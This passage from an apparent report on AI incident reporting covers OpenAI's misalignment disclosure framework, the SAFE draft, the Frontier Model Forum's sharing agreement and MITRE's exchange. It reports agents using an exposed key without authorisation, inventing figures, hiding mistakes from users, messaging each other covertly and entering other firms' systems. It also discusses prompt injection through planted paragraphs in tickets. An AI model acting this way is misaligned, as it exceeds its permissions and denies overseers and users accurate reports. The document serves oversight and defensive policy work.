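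Neither the Institute nor Irregular appears to have been under a published duty to tell all its clients about a shared fault. In August OpenAI promised clearer processes for notifying it of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices it now asks of outside testers who work on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They must isolate the test environment, check it before each test, state the limits of the exercise in the prompt, and monitor the model in real time so that a person can intervene. The list does not require testers to warn their other clients. Irregular wants clearer ways to coordinate across organisations and a pre-agreed framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts. A contract could require the tester to tell every client about a fault in a shared environment without naming the client that found it, which would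 make disclosure less awkward.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that the developer did not intend. It published the framework on 16 September.

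According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's researchers report a case to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether it needs further investigation. The company may publish before it has finished investigating or fixed the behaviour. According to Financial Express, each report is to cover what happened, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI discovered it, how far it investigated, how it interprets the case, what questions remain, and what measures it has taken or plans to take. OpenAI argues that such examples may help other developers recognise problems as their own systems reach similar capabilities.

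The first six cases came out together:

| Discovered in 2026 | Behaviour | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Agents on one training task shared files through public websites, although the task called for local files only | 153 |
| 25 May | Agents in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software repository | 114 |
| 25 May | A model used an exposed access key without authorisation, then invented the figures it had failed to find | 114 |
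| 25 May | A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 114 |
| 9 July | Several copies of a model wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user | 69 |
| 9 August | An unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries | 38 |

OpenAI published all six cases on one day, so the falling delays don't show that it was getting faster. The time it takes to publish its next case will be a better measure. Discovery can also be slow. The Indian Express dates what seems to be the case of the cited file to October 2025, about seven months before OpenAI found it.

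The framework leaves the main decisions to OpenAI, whose leaders judge which cases deserve attention. The company plans to develop objective criteria later with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Neither newspaper mentions a deadline, an outside reviewer or a duty to notify the owner of an account or key that a model has used. The owner of the exposed key, for example, would need to replace it, and a public post weeks later is a poor way to reach them. OpenAI says it is also working on ways to report such incidents to the US government.

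Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and that extended laws would be more durable than a company's voluntary promise. The cybersecurity industry has proposed a scheme called SAFE for sharing AI incident data. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* links it to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

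Forty-seven days before the compromise of Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered that the agents were leaving each other notes in a software repository. Under the framework's new procedure, the researchers who saw the notes would have sent them to senior safety leaders, who would have had to decide whether they were worth investigating. In June, on-call staff had seen similar activity and let the test continue.

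## The SAFE proposal of August 2026: a reporting scheme for agent incidents

Six weeks before OpenAI published its own disclosure framework, a group of other technology companies proposed a common one. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies that joined would report failures of their AI agents to the exchange in confidence and warn anyone affected. In return they would receive advice based on all members' reports.

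The draft came from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip maker Nvidia launched in late July, days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the text. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. The Linux Foundation issued the text as a request for comments, an early version that anyone may criticise or propose changes to.

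### Which events members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report. In the first, an AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation. The second is a breach of confidential information. In the third, an agent carries on after an operator suspects it of probing a live system without permission, so the category would cover slow human reactions as well as the agent's behaviour.

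The first kind does not require harm, so Google would have had to report its May cases if it had been a SAFE member.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a belief that the environment was simulated may explain an incident but does not remove the duty to report it. The rule was evidently written with the summer's test incidents in mind. It makes sense for victims, because a company whose key an agent has used must replace it whatever the agent's instructions were. It also avoids leaving the question of motive to the developer, who has the most to gain from a lenient answer. In the furniture-shop example, a leak of addresses by vendor B's agent would be reportable even though the agent was following a planted paragraph and nobody at B wanted the leak.

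The Drift breach fits this list poorly, because no AI system went anywhere it shouldn't have. The second kind of incident might cover the breach if it includes theft through an agent's integration, and the Linux Foundation says a SAFE review would examine supply-chain dependencies. Vendors of customer-service agents would need to know whether SAFE covers such theft, since stolen tokens rather than misbehaving agents exposed the customer data in the Drift, Gainsight and Klue breaches.

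Members would also report "certain near misses", in Axios' words. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other companies running similar systems need to know about it. He also argues that the usual way of publishing software flaws does not suit agents, because when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to number.

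Much therefore depends on which near misses count. The internal system that OpenAI's agents took over in early July belonged to OpenAI, so the event would probably have reached SAFE only as a near miss. But if the threshold were too low, SAFE would receive the flood of reports that the Frontier Model Forum warns against, because a popular helpdesk agent may receive planted instructions every day and ignore nearly all of them. The Forum wants clearly scoped definitions, based on evidence about harms, that separate reportable incidents from precursor events. For A, B and C, a workable rule might be to report a blocked instruction only if A's agent had already copied it into a record that the other vendors' agents could read.

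### The evidence members would keep

After an incident, members would preserve the agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, along with the identities, permissions and credentials involved. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a newsletter item from the web-agent company TinyFish, adds human interventions, presumably including approvals, to this list.

Suppose B's agent sends fifty customers' addresses to a stranger. The prompt shows that the model received the planted paragraph, and the tool calls show what it looked up and when. The identity record shows which account the agent used in the shop's database, and the permissions show whether that account needed access to fifty customers at once. If the approval record shows that a manager clicked "approve" before the reply went out, B also has to find out what the approval screen displayed. Without the permissions and approval records, B might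 conclude that it needs a better model when it needs an access token with narrower permissions or a clearer approval screen.

SAFE's evidence rule would help little unless members routinely kept traces for months, because a firm can't preserve traces it has already deleted. By late July, for example, a log with a 30-day limit would have held nothing from Google's May incidents. Keeping traces for that long is expensive and makes the next problem worse.

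B's trace of the leak would hold other people's data, including the fifty addresses and the shop's private instructions to the agent. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect members' existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations. B may need the shop's consent before it shows anyone the trace, and the shop may have promised its own customers that it would not pass on their data. Any credentials in the trace are also a hazard, because a key works until someone revokes it. The Drift attackers searched stolen support cases for credentials, and an exchange that collected full traces from many vendors would be an attractive target for the same kind of search.

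B could avoid much of this by sharing the redacted extracts that Ezell and colleagues propose. The exchange would need only the planted paragraph, the sequence of tool calls and a description of the permissions. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, seems to want more shared. He told Axios that the harness, the software around the model that monitors everything an agent does, is the "flight recorder", and that cybersecurity experts should have access to it after an accident.

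### The deadlines, applied to past breaches

Axios, TinyFish and Cybersecurity Dive describe the following timetable between them.

| Deadline | Recipient | What the member provides |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Affected organisations | Notice of the incident |
| 72 hours | Customers with a credible exposure of their data | Notice of the exposure |
| Four business days | SAFE | Initial confidential report |
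| 30 days | The public | Preliminary factual report |
| 90 days | Not specified in these accounts | Update on repairs |

The 30-day report is the least strict of these duties. Members would publish it "when appropriate", according to Axios, and "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. None of the three accounts specifies when the 30 days begin. They could begin with the first alert, when a firm confirms an incident or when it identifies the victim, and these events may be weeks apart.

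If the clock starts when a vendor acts on the problem, a confidential report to SAFE would have been due on Tuesday 26 August 2025, because Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on Wednesday 20 August. Salesloft, Salesforce and Google published usable details on the day of that deadline, so the exchange would have had nothing to pass on earlier unless Salesloft had reported before it was due.

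The 72-hour rule would have made more difference. Cloudflare learned of the breach on 23 August and told its own affected customers on 2 September. Under the rule, counting from 23 August, they would have heard by 26 August, a week sooner. Klue detected its intruders on 12 June 2026 and warned customers the next day without identifying the affected ones. A notice to each exposed customer by 15 June would have reached Huntress a day before the extortion emails did. Both calculations assume that the vendor knew whose data was at risk. Klue may not have known by then, and a rule cannot speed up the work of identifying affected customers.

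Google's 30 days, counted from late July, would have ended between 26 and 30 August. Google made no public statement until 18 September, about three weeks later, though the exception for constraints might have excused the delay.

These deadlines all apply to the company that had the incident. The published accounts give no deadline for SAFE to warn its other members, the step that matters most to a rival vendor. If A blocks the planted paragraph and reports it on the fourth business day, B's agent may already have opened the record. B would hear sooner only if A treated B as an "affected organisation", a term that does not obviously cover a competitor whose agent can read the same customer file but has not yet done so.

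### What the exchange would do with a report

SAFE would examine reports for failures that recur across companies and recommend safeguards against them. The Linux Foundation describes structured reviews that cover models, safeguards, tools, the environment an agent runs in, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. Where appropriate, the exchange could publish reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks, reference configurations and guidance on responding to incidents.

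These outputs would be more useful to a competitor than an account of what went wrong. B could run the planted paragraph as an overnight test against its own agent. Any vendor with a Salesforce integration could use Okta's list of approved network addresses, which stopped the Drift attackers, as a reference configuration. B could also load the twenty addresses that Google published into its monitoring software as a detection rule, without learning which rival supplied them.

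Model developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could all take part. Governments could join as "non-controlling observers", able to follow the work but not direct it. The proposal recommends that SAFE operate neutrally, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings. On 2 September, about five weeks after its launch, the alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, as The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported. The move answers one objection, that a chip maker would be running a confidential archive of other companies' failures.

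The SAFE proposal leaves open who would read the reports. Its principles include "collaborative analysis", and if members' own engineers do the analysis, a member's report goes to people who work for its competitors. This could happen even if a neutral organisation runs the exchange, so a member would want to know who the analysts are, who employs them and what they may do with what they read. A company may also hesitate to describe a breach in front of observers from an agency that could investigate it, unless observers see only findings from which the exchange has removed names.

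Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and licensed pilot, objects to SAFE's governance for a different reason. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that whoever runs SAFE will shape how the industry defines and classifies AI incidents, and that the draft gives no role to any international public institution. He compares SAFE with ICANN, which has coordinated internet names since 1998 but took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help design the categories and spread the lessons, without giving governments a veto or access to confidential reports. He also wants wider participation from the pilot phase onwards, before working practices become established.

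Accascina is also concerned about who decides what stays secret, so he proposes that reports stay confidential but the lessons from them become public by default. Exceptions would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company that had the incident could correct errors and point out risks, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe. That rule would suit small vendors, who are the least likely to have staff inside the exchange.

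### How NASA handles a pilot's report

SAFE's backers name the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as their model. It began after a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a hillside in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach those at its rival TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of reporting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the reports in 1976.

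Accascina used the system after he flew through the corner of restricted airspace near a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out the words that distinguish "you are cleared" from "remain clear". A report like his goes through these steps:

1. The pilot describes the event in writing and sends the report to NASA, online or by post.
2. NASA records the date, and analysts read the report for urgent hazards. They may telephone the pilot for details.
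3. If the report describes an accident or a crime, it falls outside the programme, and NASA passes it to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.
4. Otherwise NASA sends the part of the form with the pilot's name back as a dated receipt and keeps no record of who filed it.
5. Analysts remove other details that could identify the people involved, and the report goes into a public database. NASA also draws on the reports for a bulletin called CALLBACK.

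The receipt is valuable because the FAA may learn of the same event from a controller. The FAA can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove having reported within ten days. Under the FAA's published terms, the violation must also have been inadvertent. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, conduct that shows a lack of competence or qualification, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It binds only the FAA, so it does not stop a passenger from suing.

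TinyFish says the system has received more than a million reports without a breach of any reporter's identity, and credits this record to an independent custodian, the waiver of penalties and the removal of identities.

Boitano's flight recorder belongs to a different part of aviation safety from NASA's reporting program. Accident investigators use recorders to reconstruct crashes, while NASA's analysts work mainly from voluntary written reports. Aviation keeps the two separate, and a pilot who reports to NASA does not hand over the aircraft's data. SAFE would ask the same company for both a candid account and the complete recording, which could be used to check the account or be held against the company.

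### SAFE and its model compared

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei of RAND, a US research institute, and Lennart Heim of RAND and GovAI, offers a systematic way to compare the two schemes. Wei and Heim drew seven design decisions from a literature review, and all seven apply to both schemes.

| Design decision | NASA's system | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
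| Goal | Learning about hazards | Learning, and warning those affected |
| Who reports and who receives | Individuals report to a public agency that does not regulate them | Member organisations report to an industry exchange |
| Type of event | Unsafe situations and rule violations in aviation | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, continued probing |
| Harm required | None; accidents are excluded | None; incidents and some near misses are included |
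| Pressure to report | Voluntary, with a waiver of penalties as a reward | An agreed duty for members, with no reward |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names | Confidential at first, then a public report within 30 days where appropriate |
| After the report | Alerts, a public database and a bulletin | Shared safeguards, tests and a 90-day update |

Wei and Heim discuss whether a regulator or another agency receives the reports, how a system treats near misses, how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels fit together, and whether the legal position of reporters is clear. They offer these as design considerations and do not measure the effect of each. SAFE follows the aviation model in how it treats near misses and in not giving regulators control, but it offers reporters no legal protection.

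Who reports may matter almost as much. Under a system like NASA's, one worried OpenAI employee could have reported the agents' unauthorised messages in May without asking a manager. SAFE's duties fall on companies, so the leaders who missed the significance of those messages would also have decided whether to report them. Independent researchers could take part, but that may not help an engineer who has promised an employer confidentiality.

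Anonymity would also be harder to provide. NASA receives reports from so many pilots that removing a name and a few details usually hides the author. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so in August 2026 few could have filed a report about "an unreleased model in a cybersecurity test". More companies make customer-service agents, so SAFE might protect A, B and C better than it would protect OpenAI.

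### Reports without a safe harbour

SAFE has no safe harbour, a provision that protects a firm from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The newsletter objects that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand the same records that a member keeps for the industry's benefit. The lawyer would do so in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. A trace might show that A's on-call engineer saw odd queries on Monday and let the agent run until Thursday. TinyFish expects companies to "behave rationally", presumably by keeping less, reporting less or letting lawyers write the reports.

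The objection is sound, but it is stronger for some incidents than for others. A US company that expects a lawsuit must already preserve the relevant evidence, whether or not it belongs to an exchange. After a serious leak, SAFE would therefore add little to what A must keep beyond the confidential report, in which A explains its own failure. The added legal exposure is greatest for near misses and for incidents that no outsider has noticed, because A would otherwise have had no reason to write anything down. Krell considers reports of these events the most valuable.

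The alliance answers that security staff already share information about attacks without such protection. "There's been very little pushback," Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios, adding that people want to share. But Nvidia founded the alliance, Soriano was speaking on or shortly after launch day, and the companies with the most to lose had not joined.

The events of the summer partly support Soriano. Anthropic had no safe harbour when it alerted its victims and published an account. But it chose what to disclose, and handing full traces to an exchange would be a larger step. Google, in the same legal position, said nothing publicly for weeks.

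Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, doubts that lawmakers would grant AI companies the kind of immunity that pilots have, especially after a series of containment failures. He also points out that pilots have a reason to report their mistakes because air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray, so the FAA may already know. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed even by its owner. Flores cites an Alibaba agent called ROME, whose training team first mistook its activity for an ordinary security breach and traced it to the agent only by matching firewall times against training records. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

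Part of NASA's protection needs no new law, because a subpoena cannot make NASA reveal a pilot's name it no longer has. A host for agent incidents could do the same by extracting the planted text and the failed safeguard, returning the rest to the vendor and deleting its own copy. Plaintiffs could still demand the full trace from A, but they could not get it from the host.

### Who has joined, and the state of the draft

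The alliance's members include Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Adobe, Dell and the automation company UiPath. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers whose agents had reached other organisations' systems that year, were still missing from its website when Tech.eu reported on an open-source conference in Prague in October 2026. Asked there about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that several large companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He did not say whether OpenAI was among the applicants. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter supporting open-source AI that led to the alliance, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Tech.eu, so opposition to the alliance's general aims probably does not explain their absence.

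Weatherford conceded that "market drivers" would always make a company ask whether collaborating with rivals serves it. He pointed to the number of participants as a sign of the alliance's standing. But membership does not yet commit anyone to report an incident, because SAFE is only one of the alliance's projects and is still a draft. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced on 19 October that the software-development company had joined the alliance, describes open code, agent permissions and security documentation but does not mention SAFE.

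Although the four big developers are absent, the three vendors in the furniture shop could run such a scheme among themselves, because makers of helpdesk agents control the tokens, the filters and most of the traces. They would still depend on the model developers if the same planted paragraph worked on every agent built on one model.

The alliance has not set a public date for finishing the draft. On 2 September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed SAFE as the current request for comments, and Virtualization Review's *Nvidia-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) called it a proposed framework. Its status in December 2026 is unclear. Neither the alliance nor the Linux Foundation is known to have adopted the rules, named a custodian for the reports or received any reports. Microsoft also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum,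 whose members already have an information-sharing agreement in force.

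## Two exchanges already running: the Frontier Model Forum and MITRE

The Forum's agreement is older and much narrower than the SAFE draft. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete to build the most capable AI models, signed it in March 2025. About six months earlier, MITRE, a not-for-profit US research organisation, had opened a scheme that accepts incident reports from anyone. Neither exchange was designed mainly for companies like A, B and C, but both already pass information between competitors, which SAFE has yet to do.

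### What the Forum's members may share

The members had tried something similar on a small scale. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its products. The Forum then worked for about a year with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement is voluntary and allows members to share information in three categories:

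- Flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Examples are jailbreaks, poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, which are inputs built to make a model misbehave.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to such a model or to manipulate it. Members may share suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
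- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and model autonomy.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this scope "deliberately narrow" and argues that a short list brings together the teams that fix these problems and keeps them participating. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), likewise urged in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, that sharing channels put useful information ahead of volume.

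### What a recipient may do with a rival's warning

The agreement's permitted-use limit allows recipients to use shared information for nine purposes only.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection, profile attackers and compile indicators of compromise |
| Safe development of models | Fix known safety gaps, for example with synthetic training data |
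| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures to specific threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Build benchmarks and red-team exercises that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Advance research on responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
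| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot odd behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

Suppose A and B had signed the same terms, and A sent B a jailbreak that had worked on A's agent. B's engineers could try it on their own agent, add it to their filter and use variations of it in their next red-team exercise. B's sales staff could not tell the furniture shop that the jailbreak had worked on A's agent, because no permitted use covers winning a customer. B would still gain commercially from a better filter, but A can accept that because it would get the same benefit from B's warnings. B would break the terms if it relied on A's jailbreak to advertise that its agent resists attacks that defeat its competitors.

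The limit is hard to enforce. A cannot see B's sales meetings, and a B engineer who has read about A's weakness will still know about it when the product team plans next year's features. B could reduce the risk by sending such warnings only to security staff who don't work on sales or product planning. The Forum's public summaries of its agreement do not mention a penalty for misuse or an auditor.

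### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and computer security prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

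The Forum has published no count of the items shared, no example of a member fixing a flaw because of another's warning, and no outside check of these claims. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to 31 July 2026, has no later report on the exchange. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a working jailbreak is dangerous to publish and, with six members, even a vague case might reveal which one had the problem. But publishing yearly totals for each category and the typical time between finding a flaw and sharing it would reveal very little. Readers could then tell whether the exchange carries urgent warnings or mostly material that members were about to publish anyway.

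The exchange seems well suited to cases like the test incidents of summer 2026. The agreement's third category includes model autonomy, so the four members involved could probably have discussed the problem under its terms. On the public record, however, the first warnings came from OpenAI's announcement and then from Irregular.

### From safety to model copying

In April 2026 Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, said the three rivals were also sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher", so that the student gains much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Developers often distill their own models, but US developers have accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling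 theirs without permission. The report relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

The companies have both safety and commercial reasons to share this data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, warns that a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. Meserole adds that once someone releases such a copy openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards. One source told Bloomberg that US officials put the cost to American laboratories at billions of dollars in annual profit, and the companies fear that cheap imitations will take their customers. If Google learned from Anthropic which accounts were sending suspicious bulk requests, it could use the list to stop either a dangerous copy or a cheap competitor.

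It is unclear whether the nine permitted uses apply here. Mass requests that break a provider's terms could count as a threat under the second category, and the permitted uses include detecting possible misuse for safety and security purposes. But the Forum's February and May 2026 accounts of the exchange don't mention distillation, and Bloomberg did not report whether the three firms were sharing under the 2025 agreement or a separate arrangement.

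It is unclear whether the members would still exchange this information if the copies kept every safeguard of the original. If they would, they are protecting revenue through a body set up for safety. Nothing published shows that they have used the information to set prices or divide customers, so the evidence supports only a concern that the exchange could drift away from safety. The firms have been cautious, partly because they don't know how much antitrust law lets them share. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute that wants more of this cooperation, acknowledges that the exchanged data could include a lot of user data or information that firms use to set prices.

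The results are also uncertain. In September 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the companies were still warning about these attacks. Direct attacks might be easy to stop, but buying other people's conversations with the models was harder to prevent. Shared lists of suspicious accounts would probably miss these purchases, because the original conversations came from ordinary users.

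A, B and C could drift in the same way. They might start by sharing the addresses of people who plant instructions in tickets, and a year later one of them might propose sharing a list of customers suspected of using the agents' replies to train a cheaper helpdesk product. A permitted-use limit that covers "security" without defining it would not clearly exclude that list.

### Agent failures outside the agreement

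The Forum's three categories all concern frontier models, but many agent integration failures happen outside those models. The judgements below apply the Forum's published descriptions to cases described earlier in this report.

| Failure | Within the categories? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies integration tokens, as at Drift | Probably not | The thief reads customer records and never touches a model |
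| A planted paragraph makes an agent leak addresses | Yes, if the weakness is in a frontier model | The Forum names adversarial inputs as an example |
| An agent posts salaries in a chat that the wrong people can read | No | The model answers correctly, but the permissions are wrong |
| An agent's token covers far more records than its task needs | No | The weakness is in how someone set up the integration |
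| An agent under test enters a real company's system | Possibly | It may show a concerning degree of model autonomy |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) explains that choices about an agent's memory, its authority to use tools and the way agents delegate to one another can limit a weakness or make it worse. It asks developers, deployers and users to share responsibility for security. Meserole separates four layers: the model, the harness around it, the environment in which it runs and the outside tools it can call. In the shop's case, A may rent the model from a Forum member but build much of the rest itself.

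Meserole also says data theft is more likely when one agent can reach private data, read content from strangers and send messages out. A helpdesk agent is designed to do all three. A and the shop could remove one of these abilities, for example by having a person approve every reply that contains customer records, but they would first have to know about the danger. Under the agreement, a model developer could learn of a jailbreak from a rival and fix its model without A, B or C hearing about it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

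### MITRE's exchange, open to anyone who reports

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. The first version of MITRE's incident-sharing website appeared in September 2024, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE unit behind the project. MITRE announced the scheme the next month with more than 15 companies, as Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative* reported. The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so the salary leak in the staff chat could qualify.

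Anyone may submit an incident through the public site, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership. Members receive protected, anonymised data on incidents in AI systems that companies are running. MITRE required few fields on the form and hoped that anonymity would ease companies' worries about their reputations, according to IT Brew (2024). The scheme structures its data using STIX, a standard format for threat intelligence, as SecurityWeek reported. Security teams can load STIX records directly into their software.

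MITRE describes the data it distributes as "appropriately sanitized and technically focused". If A reported the planted paragraph, MITRE would have to remove the shop's name, the customers' addresses and A's own name. Some attacks are harder to disguise. If the paragraph tells an agent to use a tool by its exact name, anyone who has used the product may recognize it. MITRE could replace the name with a general description, such as "the customer-lookup tool", to protect A, but B would then receive slightly different text from what the attacker wrote.

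When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) announced the project's second phase in May 2025, it kept incident sharing among the aims. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies. MITRE had widened its coverage of AI agents, moved to monthly releases and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quicker analysis of a new incident. The team had also written scripts that attack a company chatbot with prompt injection. Once MITRE releases them, vendors could use the scripts to test their own products.

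These public results are more substantial than the Forum's, but they don't show how well the confidential exchange works. Cunningham and Dotter don't say how many incidents were submitted or whether any case study began as a confidential report, so MITRE could have written all the case studies from public sources.

| | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Six member firms, with a trial planned for other frontier developers | Anyone may submit; MITRE then considers the organisation for membership |
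| Subject | Three categories of frontier-model risk | Threats, attacks and accidents involving AI systems |
| Who receives reports | The member firms | Trusted contributors, in anonymised form |
| Public results | General statements about improvements | Techniques, case studies and a Rapid Response Report |
| Not published | Number of items shared, examples, any outside check | Number of incidents submitted |

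The 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank include banks, security companies and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Microsoft is the only Forum member among them. MITRE's project therefore includes buyers of AI products, unlike the Forum's exchange, but lacks most of the leading model developers. A helpdesk vendor could report to MITRE now, but it would still have to contact the developer of its agent's underlying model directly.

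### The US centre that has not opened

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a further exchange, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. Many industries have an ISAC, which collects warnings from companies in one sector, such as finance or water, and passes them on. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology that every sector uses. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, responded with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the existing centres.

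In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, told reporters that the centre had no timeline. Officials had a draft memo on how to set it up and were still weighing several options. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that they wanted to avoid duplicating private groups. Meserole argued in June that policymakers should strengthen existing channels rather than build new ones. That position favours his own organisation's exchange, but the IT industry shares it.

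The administration first launched a different project, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It is a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI developers, security firms and operators of critical infrastructure use it to coordinate the repair of software flaws, which advanced models now find in great numbers. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it checks reports, removes duplicates and sends the results to software makers. Gold Eagle might help if an AI tool found a programming error in B's product. It has no evident role when someone steals A's token or plants a paragraph in a ticket, because neither requires a flaw in the code.

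The government's proposed AI-ISAC is not known to have opened. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report, says that on 12 November 2026 the president's advisers were still discussing national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share information. A separate private body at Kennedy Space Center in Florida uses the same name and announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

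### Patterns that no single vendor can see

Pooling reports can reveal attacks that no participant would notice alone. Suppose A, B and C each investigate a suspicious instruction only after it appears in three tickets within a week. In one week A blocks the planted paragraph twice, B twice and C once. None reaches three, so none investigates. If each vendor had sent the wording and date to a neutral host, the host would have counted all five attempts.

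Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined this problem in the rules that decide when an AI incident needs wider attention. They wrote eight criteria, partly modelled on rules in public health and finance, and applied them by hand to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. One criterion covers groups of incidents that share a root cause within a set period. It made a difference when each event looked minor, as with the sexualised deepfake images that thousands of unconnected users made with the chatbot Grok.

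The grouping criterion works only if somebody has the data to apply it. Gomez and colleagues found that developers have nearly all the early evidence of most AI incidents and the least institutional incentive to report it. Spotting a pattern across companies requires data from several developers, which they think suitably anonymised sharing could supply. They conclude that reporting should be mandatory, whereas the Forum prefers voluntary sharing for early warning signs. Their study doesn't settle the disagreement, because they chose the ten cases, relied on their own judgement and did not test a pool of real company data.

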